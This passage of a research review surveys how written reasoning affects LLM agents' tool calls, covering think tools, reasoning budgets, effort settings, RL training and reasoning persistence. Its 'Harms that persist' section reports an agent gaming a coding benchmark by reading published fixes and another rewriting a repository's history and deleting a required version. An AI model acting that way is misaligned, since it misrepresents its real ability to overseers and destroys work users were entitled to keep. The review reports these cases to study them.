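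The 20-point gain therefore combines the effects of a tool and a prompt. Anthropic didn't report a run with the examples but without the tool, so the instructions alone might account for much of the gain. Verma and colleagues' point about similarity is relevant again, because the examples came from the same domain as the test.

Still, it makes sense that the airline tasks benefited more. Their policy has complicated rules about baggage, payment and flight changes, which vary with the customer's membership level and cabin class. In *τ-bench*, removing the policy from GPT-4o's prompt lowered its score by 4.4 points in retail and 22.4 in airline. An agent that has just looked up a booking has to compare it with those rules before acting, and a thought lets it do so in writing.

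Anthropic also measured a small but statistically significant gain of 1.6% on SWE-bench, the set of software bugs, by comparing 30 runs with the tool to 144 without it. The company found no benefit in tasks that needed a single call or several parallel calls, or in tasks with simple instructions. It has since recommended extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature has improved.

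### Removing the tool from a puzzle solver

In July 2026, Moghe and Chin published a more controlled test of a think tool in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*. They used puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids demonstrate a rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Their model was DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in thinking turned off. Five agents first looked for patterns in the pairs. Five others then read those findings and wrote programs to apply the rule, and software checked each program by running it on the known pairs.

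The researchers removed the think tool from the agents that wrote the programs and left the rest of the system alone. The share of puzzles solved in two attempts (pass@2) fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, or from 230 to 207 of 400 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is 2.50 to 9.00 percentage points. The cost per puzzle fell by 32%, from 25 to 17 cents, so each solved puzzle cost about 43 cents with the tool and 33 cents without it.

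This is good evidence that the thoughts helped, since the model, the puzzles and the kind of feedback stayed the same. But the agents without them still wrote some reasoning, because the tool for submitting a program had fields for a summary and for reasoning, and the pattern-finding agents kept their think tools. Moghe and Chin also say they can't tell whether the benefit came from writing more text or from having a private place to write it.

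### Reasoning inside the call

Think tools add a separate call. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, put the reasoning inside the call itself by adding an optional "think" argument to every function. For a function f with ordinary arguments p,

f′(p, think) = f(p)

so the extra text can't affect what the function does. It can affect which arguments the model writes. If x is the user's request and c is the context, the model generates the call in two stages:

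P(p, think | x, c) = P(think | x, c) · P(p | x, c, think)

The model must write the think field before the arguments, because text written afterward could only comment on arguments it had already chosen. When the software classifies an argument as complex, it also prompts the model for reasoning about that argument alone. A database query, for instance, might get one explanation for the choice of table and another for the filter. The software removes all of this reasoning before it runs the function.

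On ToolBench, a large collection of tasks that use real web services, the average pass rate rose by 1.7 to 2.5 points in all seven models. GPT-4o rose from 57.5% to 59.2% and Qwen2.5-7B from 28.7% to 31.2%. The gains were several times the variation between three repeated runs. Both conditions ran inside a ReAct loop, so the models were already writing a thought before each call. The figures therefore measure the effect of extra reasoning closer to the arguments. Wei and colleagues also refined the wording of the think fields over five rounds, which may account for part of the gain.

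The difference was much larger when a GPT-4o judge compared the arguments from the two methods. It rated those written with a think field better in 69.6% of cases and the ordinary ones better in 18.2%. The ordinary ones tended to be rated better when the function was simple and had one argument. Pass rates rose by only about two points, so most of the arguments the judge preferred can't have changed whether a task succeeded.

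Moghe and Chin found a far larger effect where the model had no other chance to reason. They asked it to answer puzzles in a single generation, without tools. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 30.0% when they added a reasoning field before the answer field. The longer prompt also told the model to use the new field, but the model, puzzles and settings were the same.

### Better-looking reasoning, no clear gain

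More detailed instructions about how to reason can change a model's written reasoning without improving its actions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) showed this with a simulated chemistry problem. An agent has five rounds of experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms governs a reaction. In each round it chooses the starting concentrations, and software returns noisy measurements and a score for how well each mechanism fits them. The agent succeeds if the true mechanism fits the accumulated data best after the last round, so its written reasoning can help only through the experiments it chooses.

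The standard prompt told the agent to track plausible mechanisms and choose informative experiments. The alternative prompt listed four steps: update beliefs from the data, identify how the remaining hypotheses differ, design an experiment to distinguish them, and predict the result under each hypothesis. Across nine models, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

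Model judges gave all nine models higher average scores for prediction under the four-step prompt than under the standard prompt. Apparently a model can learn from a prompt to state sharper predictions without choosing better experiments, so teaching these steps may not raise accuracy, even though stronger agents tended to score higher on prediction and experiment design under the standard prompt.

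Kuroki and colleagues caution that their intervals don't show the two prompts to be equivalent, since an effect of a few points could fall within them. Both prompts also elicited reasoning, so the experiment tests whether a prescribed structure improves on the reasoning a model already produces.

### Editing and deleting thoughts

Average scores don't show whether a particular thought changed the call that followed it. Researchers can test this more directly by editing the thought and observing what the model does next. Yao and colleagues did this by hand in one ALFWorld game, and more systematic tests appeared in 2026.

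*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested models on 400 pairs of possible ALFWorld actions, one better than the other, after inserting a plausible but wrong argument for the worse one. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time and chose the right action only 2.25% of the time. A version trained to evaluate actions followed it 28.25% of the time and was right 50.75% of the time. This shows that the text before a decision can control it. But the model didn't write that argument, and it might rely less on its own reasoning when that reasoning only restates a choice it would have made anyway.

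*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) supports both parts of that interpretation. In a simple grid world, editing the reasoning text strongly changed which action the model preferred, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive the model would be had much less effect. But the model's preference usually settled well before the reasoning ended.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a version of the test for a whole trajectory. The method replaces the thought at step k with one that contradicts it, written do(sₖ = s′ₖ), and reruns the agent from that point. If the final answer changes, it depended on the thought. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the agent regenerates every later step. It may have ignored the false thought, or it may have acted on it, read a result that exposed the mistake and recovered. Testing whether a thought affects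 the next call therefore requires comparing that call in the original and altered runs.

Deleting old thoughts tests how long they stay useful. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) compares a model's next-token predictions with and without its earlier reasoning. It also reports experiments that delete the reasoning after the agent has written the relevant code to disk, and others that hide feedback the agent has already seen. A thought may matter when the agent first works something out but become redundant once a file or tool result contains the same information, so a deletion that has no effect late in a task doesn't prove that the thought was useless when the agent wrote it.

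### Why the effects range from zero to large

A thought can correct a decision that would have been wrong, and it can spoil one that would have been right. Let s be the share of decisions that are right without a thought, f the chance that a thought fixes a wrong decision, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. The change in the share of right decisions is

Δ = (1 − s)f − sb

As an invented example, suppose that an agent makes the right decision 95% of the time without thoughts, and that adding thoughts corrects half of its errors but turns 0.5% of its right decisions into wrong ones. Its accuracy per decision rises to about 97%. If a task takes three decisions and one error ruins it, success rises from 86% to 91%. If the task takes 30 decisions, success rises from 21% to 40%. The same small improvement per decision can therefore matter much more in a long task than in a short one,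 which would help to explain why ReAct gained so much more in ALFWorld than in question answering. ToolSandbox scenarios were also short, needing fewer than four tool calls on average.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because the airline and retail tasks in *τ-bench* have the same form. They differ in how much the agent must work out between reading a result and acting on it. When an error message makes the next call almost obvious, s is already high and there are few mistakes for thoughts to fix. But s is lower, and f is probably higher, when the agent must apply several rules to a booking.

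The baseline matters just as much, because an agent that already reasons has corrected its easier mistakes. The errors that remain are ones its reasoning failed to catch, so f is small for any reasoning added on top. This would explain the two-point gains from think fields inside a ReAct loop and the lack of a clear gain from the four-step prompt. It also fits Moghe and Chin's finding that accuracy doubled when they added a reasoning field to a prompt that had asked only for an answer.

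Finally, f and b depend on the model. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed most of its ALFWorld thoughts with invalid actions, so a placebo could replace them without reducing its success rate, while the same replacement cut Claude 3 Opus's successes by nearly half. A difference between models could also explain why the think function failed in 2024 and the think tool succeeded in 2025, although Anthropic changed the prompt as well as the model.

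The ARC ablation fits this account least well. Without the think tool, its agents solved 23 fewer puzzles, even though they had a reasoning field in every submission and detailed notes from five other agents. Some room to reason was evidently not enough for that model on those puzzles.

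## How much reasoning helps and when it harms

The length of a thought affects how likely it is to fix a wrong decision or spoil a right one. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) measured this on 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, each with two to four functions to choose from and one call to make. The model reasoned up to a fixed token limit, at which point software cut it off and added a line asking for the call. With a limit of zero, the model wrote the call immediately. The table shows the percentage of correct calls.

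| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 29.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 36.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 14.0 | 57.5 |

Of these budgets, 32 tokens (about 25 words) was best for all three models, though the two Qwen models did slightly better with 16. With 256 tokens, the Qwen models did far worse than without reasoning, while Phi-3-mini still did much better than without it.

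Raising the reasoning budget from 0 to 32 tokens fixed 60 of the 1.5B model's 112 wrong calls, but it also broke 20 of its 88 correct ones. In the earlier notation, f was about 0.54 and b about 0.23. The net gain was large mainly because the model had so many errors to fix.

### Brief reasoning picks the function

Qi sorted the 1.5B model's errors by type. The figures are percentages of all 200 tasks.

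| Budget | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Right function, wrong arguments | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |

Brief reasoning almost eliminated wrong choices of function. For example, when asked for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, the model wrote that it could use Heron's formula and then called the function of that name. Argument errors became more common, probably because the model now chose the right function in tasks where it still got the arguments wrong.

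With 256 tokens, the model again chose wrong functions and often called ones that weren't on the list. For a question about the weather at certain coordinates, it called "photosynthesis.process". Qi concludes that long reasoning misdirects the model. Another possible explanation is that the Qwen models kept generating after they finished reasoning and produced unrelated text. They used every token of every budget, even when they had 512 tokens to choose among a few functions. Phi-3-mini ended its reasoning early in 68% of tasks when it had 256 tokens, and its accuracy fell much less.

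Qi ruled out the possibility that the models had forgotten the output format. Repeating the format instructions just before the call raised the 1.5B model's accuracy with 32 tokens from 63% to 75% on 100 tasks, but lowered it from 22% to 15% with 256 tokens.

Qi designed a template called Function-Routing CoT in response to this error pattern. The prompt ends with "Function:", so the model has to start its reasoning with a function name. It then lists the key arguments and writes the call. This took at most 30 tokens and scored 64.0% with the 1.5B model and 83.0% with the 7B, about the same as 32 tokens of free reasoning. Its advantage was that the models never used an invented function in their final calls. Free reasoning with 16 tokens was more accurate, at 71.5% and 84.5%, but finding that budget took a separate search.

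Software can also prevent calls to invented functions by forcing the final call to use a name from the list. Qi tried this after 32 tokens of free reasoning, and the 7B model scored only 63.5%. It always chose the right function but often got the arguments wrong. Since the same model scored 82.5% with no constraint, the forced text probably disrupted what the model wrote next. The result is therefore weak evidence that the template works better than better-designed ways of constraining the output.

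These experiments don't support a 32-token limit for agents in general. The models were small and not specially trained to reason, the software cut off their reasoning before it was finished, and each task was a single call with no observation to interpret. Qi expects models with that training to do best with higher token limits.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

Every task in Qi's experiments needed a call. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when they need one. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 2,700 test tasks in 18 environments, each with three levels of difficulty. The tasks include calculations that may be too large to do without a calculator, questions about facts the model may not know, and procedures that may be too long to trace reliably. An easy factual question might be about the capital of France, while a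 hard one is about something the researchers made up. Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama 3 models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks and 16% of the hard ones.

The models called tools too readily. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers then told the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. The table shows the results for four models on the 2,250 tasks that don't require a chain of calls.

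| Model | Accuracy (%), standard prompt | Accuracy (%), reasoning first | Calls, standard prompt | Calls, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 | 83.4 | 2,118 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 | 92.0 | 2,211 | 1,589 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 31.2 | 3,708 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 47.9 | 4,377 | 0 |

This was a reasonable trade for Qwen3-14B, which made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points. But reasoning also led the models to skip calls they needed. When the prompt added that tools were expensive, the 14B model lost 6.6 points of accuracy per call saved on easy tasks and 34.7 on hard ones.

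The Llama models failed differently. They wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call. The 70B model's 47.9% is close to the 53.0% it scored across the whole benchmark without tools. The models failed to put their intended calls into the required format, which is weak evidence about whether their reasoning was sound.

Reasoning helped most on tasks with three dependent steps, where it raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 21.2% to 55.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps small models plan chains of calls. With reasoning, however, the model made only 345 calls on 450 of these tasks, down from 1,180, so it must have worked out many of the answers without tools.

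### What the hidden states contain

To find out whether the models had the information they needed to decide, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. They first labeled 900 training tasks by whether the model could solve them without tools. For each task they recorded the hidden state h, the numbers the model computes in its layers, at the last token of the prompt. They then fitted weights w to predict whether the model would need a tool:

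p(tool needed) = σ(w · h + w₀)

where σ converts any number to a probability. The model had written nothing at this point. On new tasks, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe scored above 0.9 even for the two Llama models that stopped making calls.

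The researchers also used the probe to steer the models, starting each response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, a better tradeoff than any of the prompts achieved. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell much further, from 79.5% to 69.7%.

The paper's title claims that agents "already know" when to call tools. The results show that information about tool need is present before any reasoning, and that the models use it poorly in their written assessments. But the probe was trained on 900 examples of what the model could and couldn't do, while the prompted model was given none. The probe may also rely on surface cues, such as very long numbers. A probe trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones did somewhat worse, with 82.2% accuracy against 84.8% for a similar number of calls, and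 Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't rule out such cues.

For a yes-or-no decision like this one, written reasoning may add little to what the model has already computed. This agrees with the earlier finding that an agent's preferred action usually settles before its reasoning ends. Reasoning can still matter when the model has to work out an answer or the arguments of a call, which the probe doesn't cover.

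### Reasoning training and invented tools

Training a model to reason can also make it more likely to call tools that don't exist. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld the tool. One test gave the model no tools, and the other gave it only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to admit that it couldn't help, and a model judge counted the cases where the tested model invented or misused a tool instead.

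In the main experiment, the team trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks, using the same data, reward and settings. Only one version had to think before each call.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no tools (%) | Hallucination, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
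| Trained to think first | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. But the version that reasoned first also learned the task much better, so it may have acquired a stronger habit of calling tools. In the irrelevant-tool test, the prompt for reasoning models also included an instruction to think and then call a function, which encourages them to call the irrelevant tool. However, training on math problems without tools also raised the rates, which is harder to explain by a habit of calling tools.

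Turning on reasoning in an already trained model had a smaller effect. When only an irrelevant tool was available, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. In the other three comparisons, which covered Qwen3-32B and the test with no tools, the rate rose by 1.3 to 4.1 points, which could be due to chance with 296 requests.

Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given barely helped, lowering the rate at which it did so from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered the rate to 55.8% but also reduced the task reward from 0.45 to 0.34.

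A later study suggests that the choice of training examples matters a great deal. *R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trained small models to reason before calling tools, but in about a fifth of the examples no tool was suitable and the model was rewarded for declining. When the reward depended only on correct output, the share of irrelevant requests that Qwen2.5-7B declined on the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 87.9% to 96.9%, and Llama-3.2-3B's share rose from 54.1% to 90.3%. Learning to reason therefore doesn't have to make a model call tools inappropriately.

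Cheng and colleagues were more concerned about reasoning that has no connection to the call it precedes. They measured how useful a piece of reasoning R was by giving it to a separate student model:

usefulness = v(R | Q, T) − v₀(Q, T)

Here v is the student's success rate on query Q with tools T after reading R, and v₀ is its success rate without R. Models trained by other methods averaged below zero on this measure, so their reasoning made the student worse on average. Adding this measure to the reward, along with one for explaining the arguments, raised Llama-3.2-3B's overall accuracy from 64.3% to 72.2% but lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 56.7% to 54.4%.

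### Effort settings in newer models

Many current models have an "effort" setting that lets the user choose how much they reason. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026; a different team from When2Tool's) compared these settings in eight models. One of its benchmarks was Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

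| Model | Reasoning off | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | n/a | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Kimi K3 | n/a | 77.5 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 36.0 | 37.1 |

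Of the seven models with a low reasoning setting, six did better at their highest setting than at low, and none collapsed as Qwen2.5 did. But Claude Sonnet 5 did as well with reasoning off as at its highest setting, and Inkling did best with reasoning off. Agents can make up for less reasoning by taking more turns. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 turns with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort.

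Each task ran only once per setting, so the standard errors are about four or five points and Kimi K3's drop at the top setting could be due to chance. Some tasks solved at lower effort also failed at higher effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from the high setting to the highest, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. However, on another benchmark, with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

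Results from other interactive tasks are similarly uneven. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use tools to judge other agents' work. On a score that penalizes both missed and false successes, GPT-5-mini got 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 77 with or without thinking. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested agents that build statistical models. Higher effort used more tokens but appeared to improve results on only some measures.

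More effort can't raise a score that is already at the maximum, so a flat result doesn't always mean that effort is useless. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the same scores at all five effort levels on two software tasks because it solved both completely each time. Errors in the checking software made it appear to miss two points on one of them.

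### Harms that persist

Higher reasoning effort changes what agents do as well as how long they think. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that, at higher effort, agents can devote a smaller share of their reasoning to drawing conclusions from what they have and a larger share to retrieving information, checking work and recovering from errors. This can be useful, but it also gives agents more opportunity to look for shortcuts.

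On 44 software bugs from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 61.4% at low reasoning effort to 77.3% at the highest. The share of tasks on which it read the published fix in the project's history also rose, from 15.9% to 75.0%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings. For this model and this small sample, the gain from more effort seems to have come from reading the published fixes.

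More reasoning can also lead an agent to observe less. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. In 28 of the tasks, the agent was supposed to notice a problem in the shared workspace that nobody had been assigned. Kimi passed 52% of these runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort, it wrote 26% more text but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, concentrating on its own assignment and reading less of the workspace. This is the clearest case of overthinking in a current model, because the extra reasoning displaced calls that would have revealed the problem.

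More checking doesn't guarantee that an agent checks the right thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history and removed a version the task required it to keep. Its lower-effort run passed. Higher effort can also add cost on tasks that don't need it. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort setting, the highest setting raised its average cost from $0.27 to $1.24.

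Some mistakes persist even when the model reasons more. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest effort, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect.

The evidence that the other harms persist is weaker. The collapse with long reasoning and the disappearance of tool calls occurred in older models, and neither appears in the Terminal-Bench results. The studies of invented tools used mostly small open models, so they don't show how common the problem is in larger, newer models.

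### Choosing when to reason

An agent could save effort by predicting whether reasoning will help or harm on a given task. Qi tried to predict this from the model's uncertainty over the function names before it reasoned, but no cutoff beat giving every task 32 reasoning tokens. Sun and colleagues asked models to pick an effort level from the task description, but the choices had no consistent advantage over random ones.

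Raising the effort only after a failure worked better. The agent starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an outside check rejects its work. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cost 30.5% less than always using maximum effort. The comparison gives the two-stage method an advantage, because the agent gets a second attempt and is told whether its first one failed. The method also needs a reliable check, which many real tasks lack.

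Another option is to train the choice into the model, as Paglieri and colleagues did for planning. During the reinforcement learning mentioned earlier, their agent tried to maximize

E[Σₜ γᵗ (Rₜ − dₜ · Cₜ)]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, dₜ is 1 if the agent writes a plan and 0 otherwise, Cₜ is the cost of the plan's tokens, and γ discounts later rewards.

In the survival game Crafter, agents trained this way learned from less experience than agents trained without plans, and they reached complex goals more consistently. After reinforcement learning, they could also follow plans written by people. With those plans they completed the game by collecting diamonds, which they couldn't do with their own plans.

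## Reasoning learned in training and kept between calls

Paglieri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach an agent when to plan. Developers now use similar training for the whole loop of reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result, and models trained this way can run the loop with no examples in the prompt. The first ReAct agents, by contrast, wrote thoughts mainly because their prompts contained examples, although fine-tuning smaller models on successful trajectories also worked well. Lambert describes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a step change in multistep tool use, and ReAct as related earlier work.

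### Imitation and trial and error

The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the next part of a written trajectory, whether that is a thought or a call. This teaches the format and basic tool selection, and according to Lambert it is often enough as a foundation. But the model trains only on trajectories from people or other models, so after a mistake of its own it may be in a situation that none of the examples covered.

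In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own mistakes during training. A typical round has three steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt is a full trajectory, with calls that software executes.
2. A program or a judge gives each attempt a reward, usually for the final result.
3. Training makes the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable.

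A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the reward Rᵢ of attempt i with the rewards of the other attempts:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If one of four attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one gets A = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. In simplified form, the update to the model's weights is

Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₖ mᵢₖ ∇ log π(yᵢₖ | earlier text)

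where yᵢₖ is token k of attempt i and ∇ log π is the direction of change that would make this token more probable. The mask m is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that a tool returned.

The mask keeps the model from learning to predict what a tool will return. Without it, a model trained on successful weather queries could learn to write "25 degrees" itself. The model still reads the masked tool output. Developers normally mask tool outputs in supervised fine-tuning too.

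A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce the thoughts in its examples. When the reward instead depends only on the outcome, nothing specifies what a thought should contain, and a thought becomes more probable if the attempts that include it tend to succeed. The model can then discover useful reasoning that no example showed, but training can also reinforce a pointless thought that happened to occur in a successful attempt.

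Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems alone to use a Python interpreter. The model gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, and it could gain or lose another point for the format of its calls. Before this training, giving the model the interpreter lowered its average across seven benchmarks from 27.2 to 19.7. After training, it averaged 52.0 with the interpreter. On the three benchmarks that went beyond competition math, the corresponding averages were 44.7, 38.7 and 53.2. The comparison doesn't include a model trained by reinforcement learning without the interpreter, so part of the gain may come from better reasoning in general.

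A single reward at the end also makes it hard to tell which actions helped. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes trajectories of up to 192,000 tokens with thousands of actions. MiniMax first fine-tuned its models on examples that mixed reasoning with tool use, then used reinforcement learning with extra rewards along the way. The company penalized malformed calls, rewarded well-structured reasoning, and rewarded finishing quickly, which encourages parallel calls.

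GRPO has a further problem when the model can choose to answer without a tool. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that models rarely used the tool, and that the few attempts that used it often all failed. This left few successes for training to reinforce on the questions where the tool mattered most. The study also generated 16 continuations from the same reasoning before the first call and got several different kinds of call, so even in a model that reasons first, the reasoning doesn't fully determine the call.

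### Interleaved thinking and persistence

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* defines interleaved thinking as a trajectory of the form

τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, r_T, a_T, o_T)

where rₜ is the reasoning at turn t, aₜ the action and oₜ the observation. Each piece of reasoning can draw on everything before it, including earlier reasoning. The report contrasts this with front-loaded reasoning, where the model does all its thinking before the first action, and with stateless reasoning, where the model thinks at every turn but software deletes the earlier thoughts first.

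Keeping the earlier thoughts is called reasoning-state persistence. If Hₜ is the context at the start of turn t and ⊕ means "followed by", the two options are

Kept: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ rₜ ⊕ aₜ ⊕ oₜ

Discarded: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ aₜ ⊕ oₜ

The first line is essentially the 2022 definition of ReAct, in which thoughts were ordinary text and stayed in the context. Discarding thoughts became an issue with reasoning models, which write much longer thoughts in a separate part of their output. DeepSeek-R1 dropped its reasoning as soon as the next round of messages arrived. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek tried this with tools, the model had to reason through the whole problem again for every call.

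To illustrate what gets lost, suppose a user reports that a web page shows the wrong date for some orders and asks an agent to fix it.

| Turn | Thought | Call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either the stored date is wrong or the page displays it wrongly. Check a stored one first. | Look up an affected order | Placed May 3 at 23:30 UTC by a customer in Madrid |
| 2 | That was 1:30 a.m. on May 4 in Madrid, but the page shows May 3. The stored date is fine, so the page must be ignoring time zones. | Open the page's date code | The code formats every date in UTC |
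| 3 | This confirms it. Convert to the customer's time zone and leave the database alone. | Edit the date code | Tests pass |

If software deletes the first two thoughts before turn 3, the model still has the order record and the code, but not the conclusion that the database is correct or the reason it opened the file. It can work both out again, but that takes more tokens and adds another chance of error. It might instead look for the bug somewhere else, because the record and the page both give May 3.

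Everything in this example can be recovered from the observations, but a decision that never appeared in a call or a reply, such as which of two equally good fixes to try first, would be lost.

### How much difference keeping it makes

MiniMax (2025) published scores for its M2 model both with earlier reasoning kept and with it discarded. The benchmarks cover software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), customer service (τ²-bench), hard web searches (BrowseComp) and questions that need several tools or searches (GAIA and xBench).

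| Benchmark | Kept | Discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

Every score was higher when the reasoning was kept, although the 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, could be due to chance. However, MiniMax's later report lists software engineering among the areas that gain most, but gives no figures.

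MiniMax trained M2 on trajectories that included earlier reasoning, so deleting that reasoning gave the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. The figures are good evidence that M2's users should keep the reasoning, but weaker evidence that keeping it between calls is better in general, because a model trained without earlier reasoning might have learned to work adequately without it.

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, May 2026) reports a similar comparison with small models that solve math and science problems by writing Python. Keeping the reasoning raised the score on all seven benchmarks. The largest relative gain, about 16%, was on AIME 2025, a math competition with 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. With eight attempts at each problem, that is ten more correct answers out of 240. The relative gain on the easier MATH500 was 3.2%.

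Those two comparisons mainly concern whether the model keeps its reasoning from one tool call to the next. Other studies look at what happens when the user sends a new message. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning raised scores by about 2 to 5% for Qwen3 models on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks.

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) used the same family of tasks and found a much wider range. The researchers ran eight open models three times with the reasoning from earlier user requests kept and three times with it deleted, always keeping the reasoning for the current request. The effect of deletion ranged from a gain of 3.9 points to a loss of 51.3. Model size didn't explain the differences, since models with about 32 billion parameters covered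 nearly the whole range. The researchers conclude that developers have to test each new model, which takes one run with the earlier reasoning and one without.

Keeping reasoning can also worsen results in conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of goal-directed dialogue, such as persuading someone to donate. When the model kept its reasoning between messages, its average result was worse in three kinds and slightly better in the fourth.

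### Why deletion sometimes costs almost nothing

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separated the benefit of writing reasoning from the benefit of keeping it. The agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. A background process occasionally switched a file's lock and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work out which files were locked from the history, which stayed in the context in every condition.

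For Qwen3-8B, reasoning before each command lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule by 20.9 percentage points, even though software deleted the reasoning after each turn. Keeping the reasoning lowered the share by another 0.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Keeping it helped more in episodes of sixteen turns instead of eight, where it cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7%.

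Old reasoning can also be out of date. In one test, the agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then an announced switch locked it. When the agent had to act without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes in the context and in 10 of 75 without them. Fresh reasoning made it respond to the announcement more often, but still far from always.

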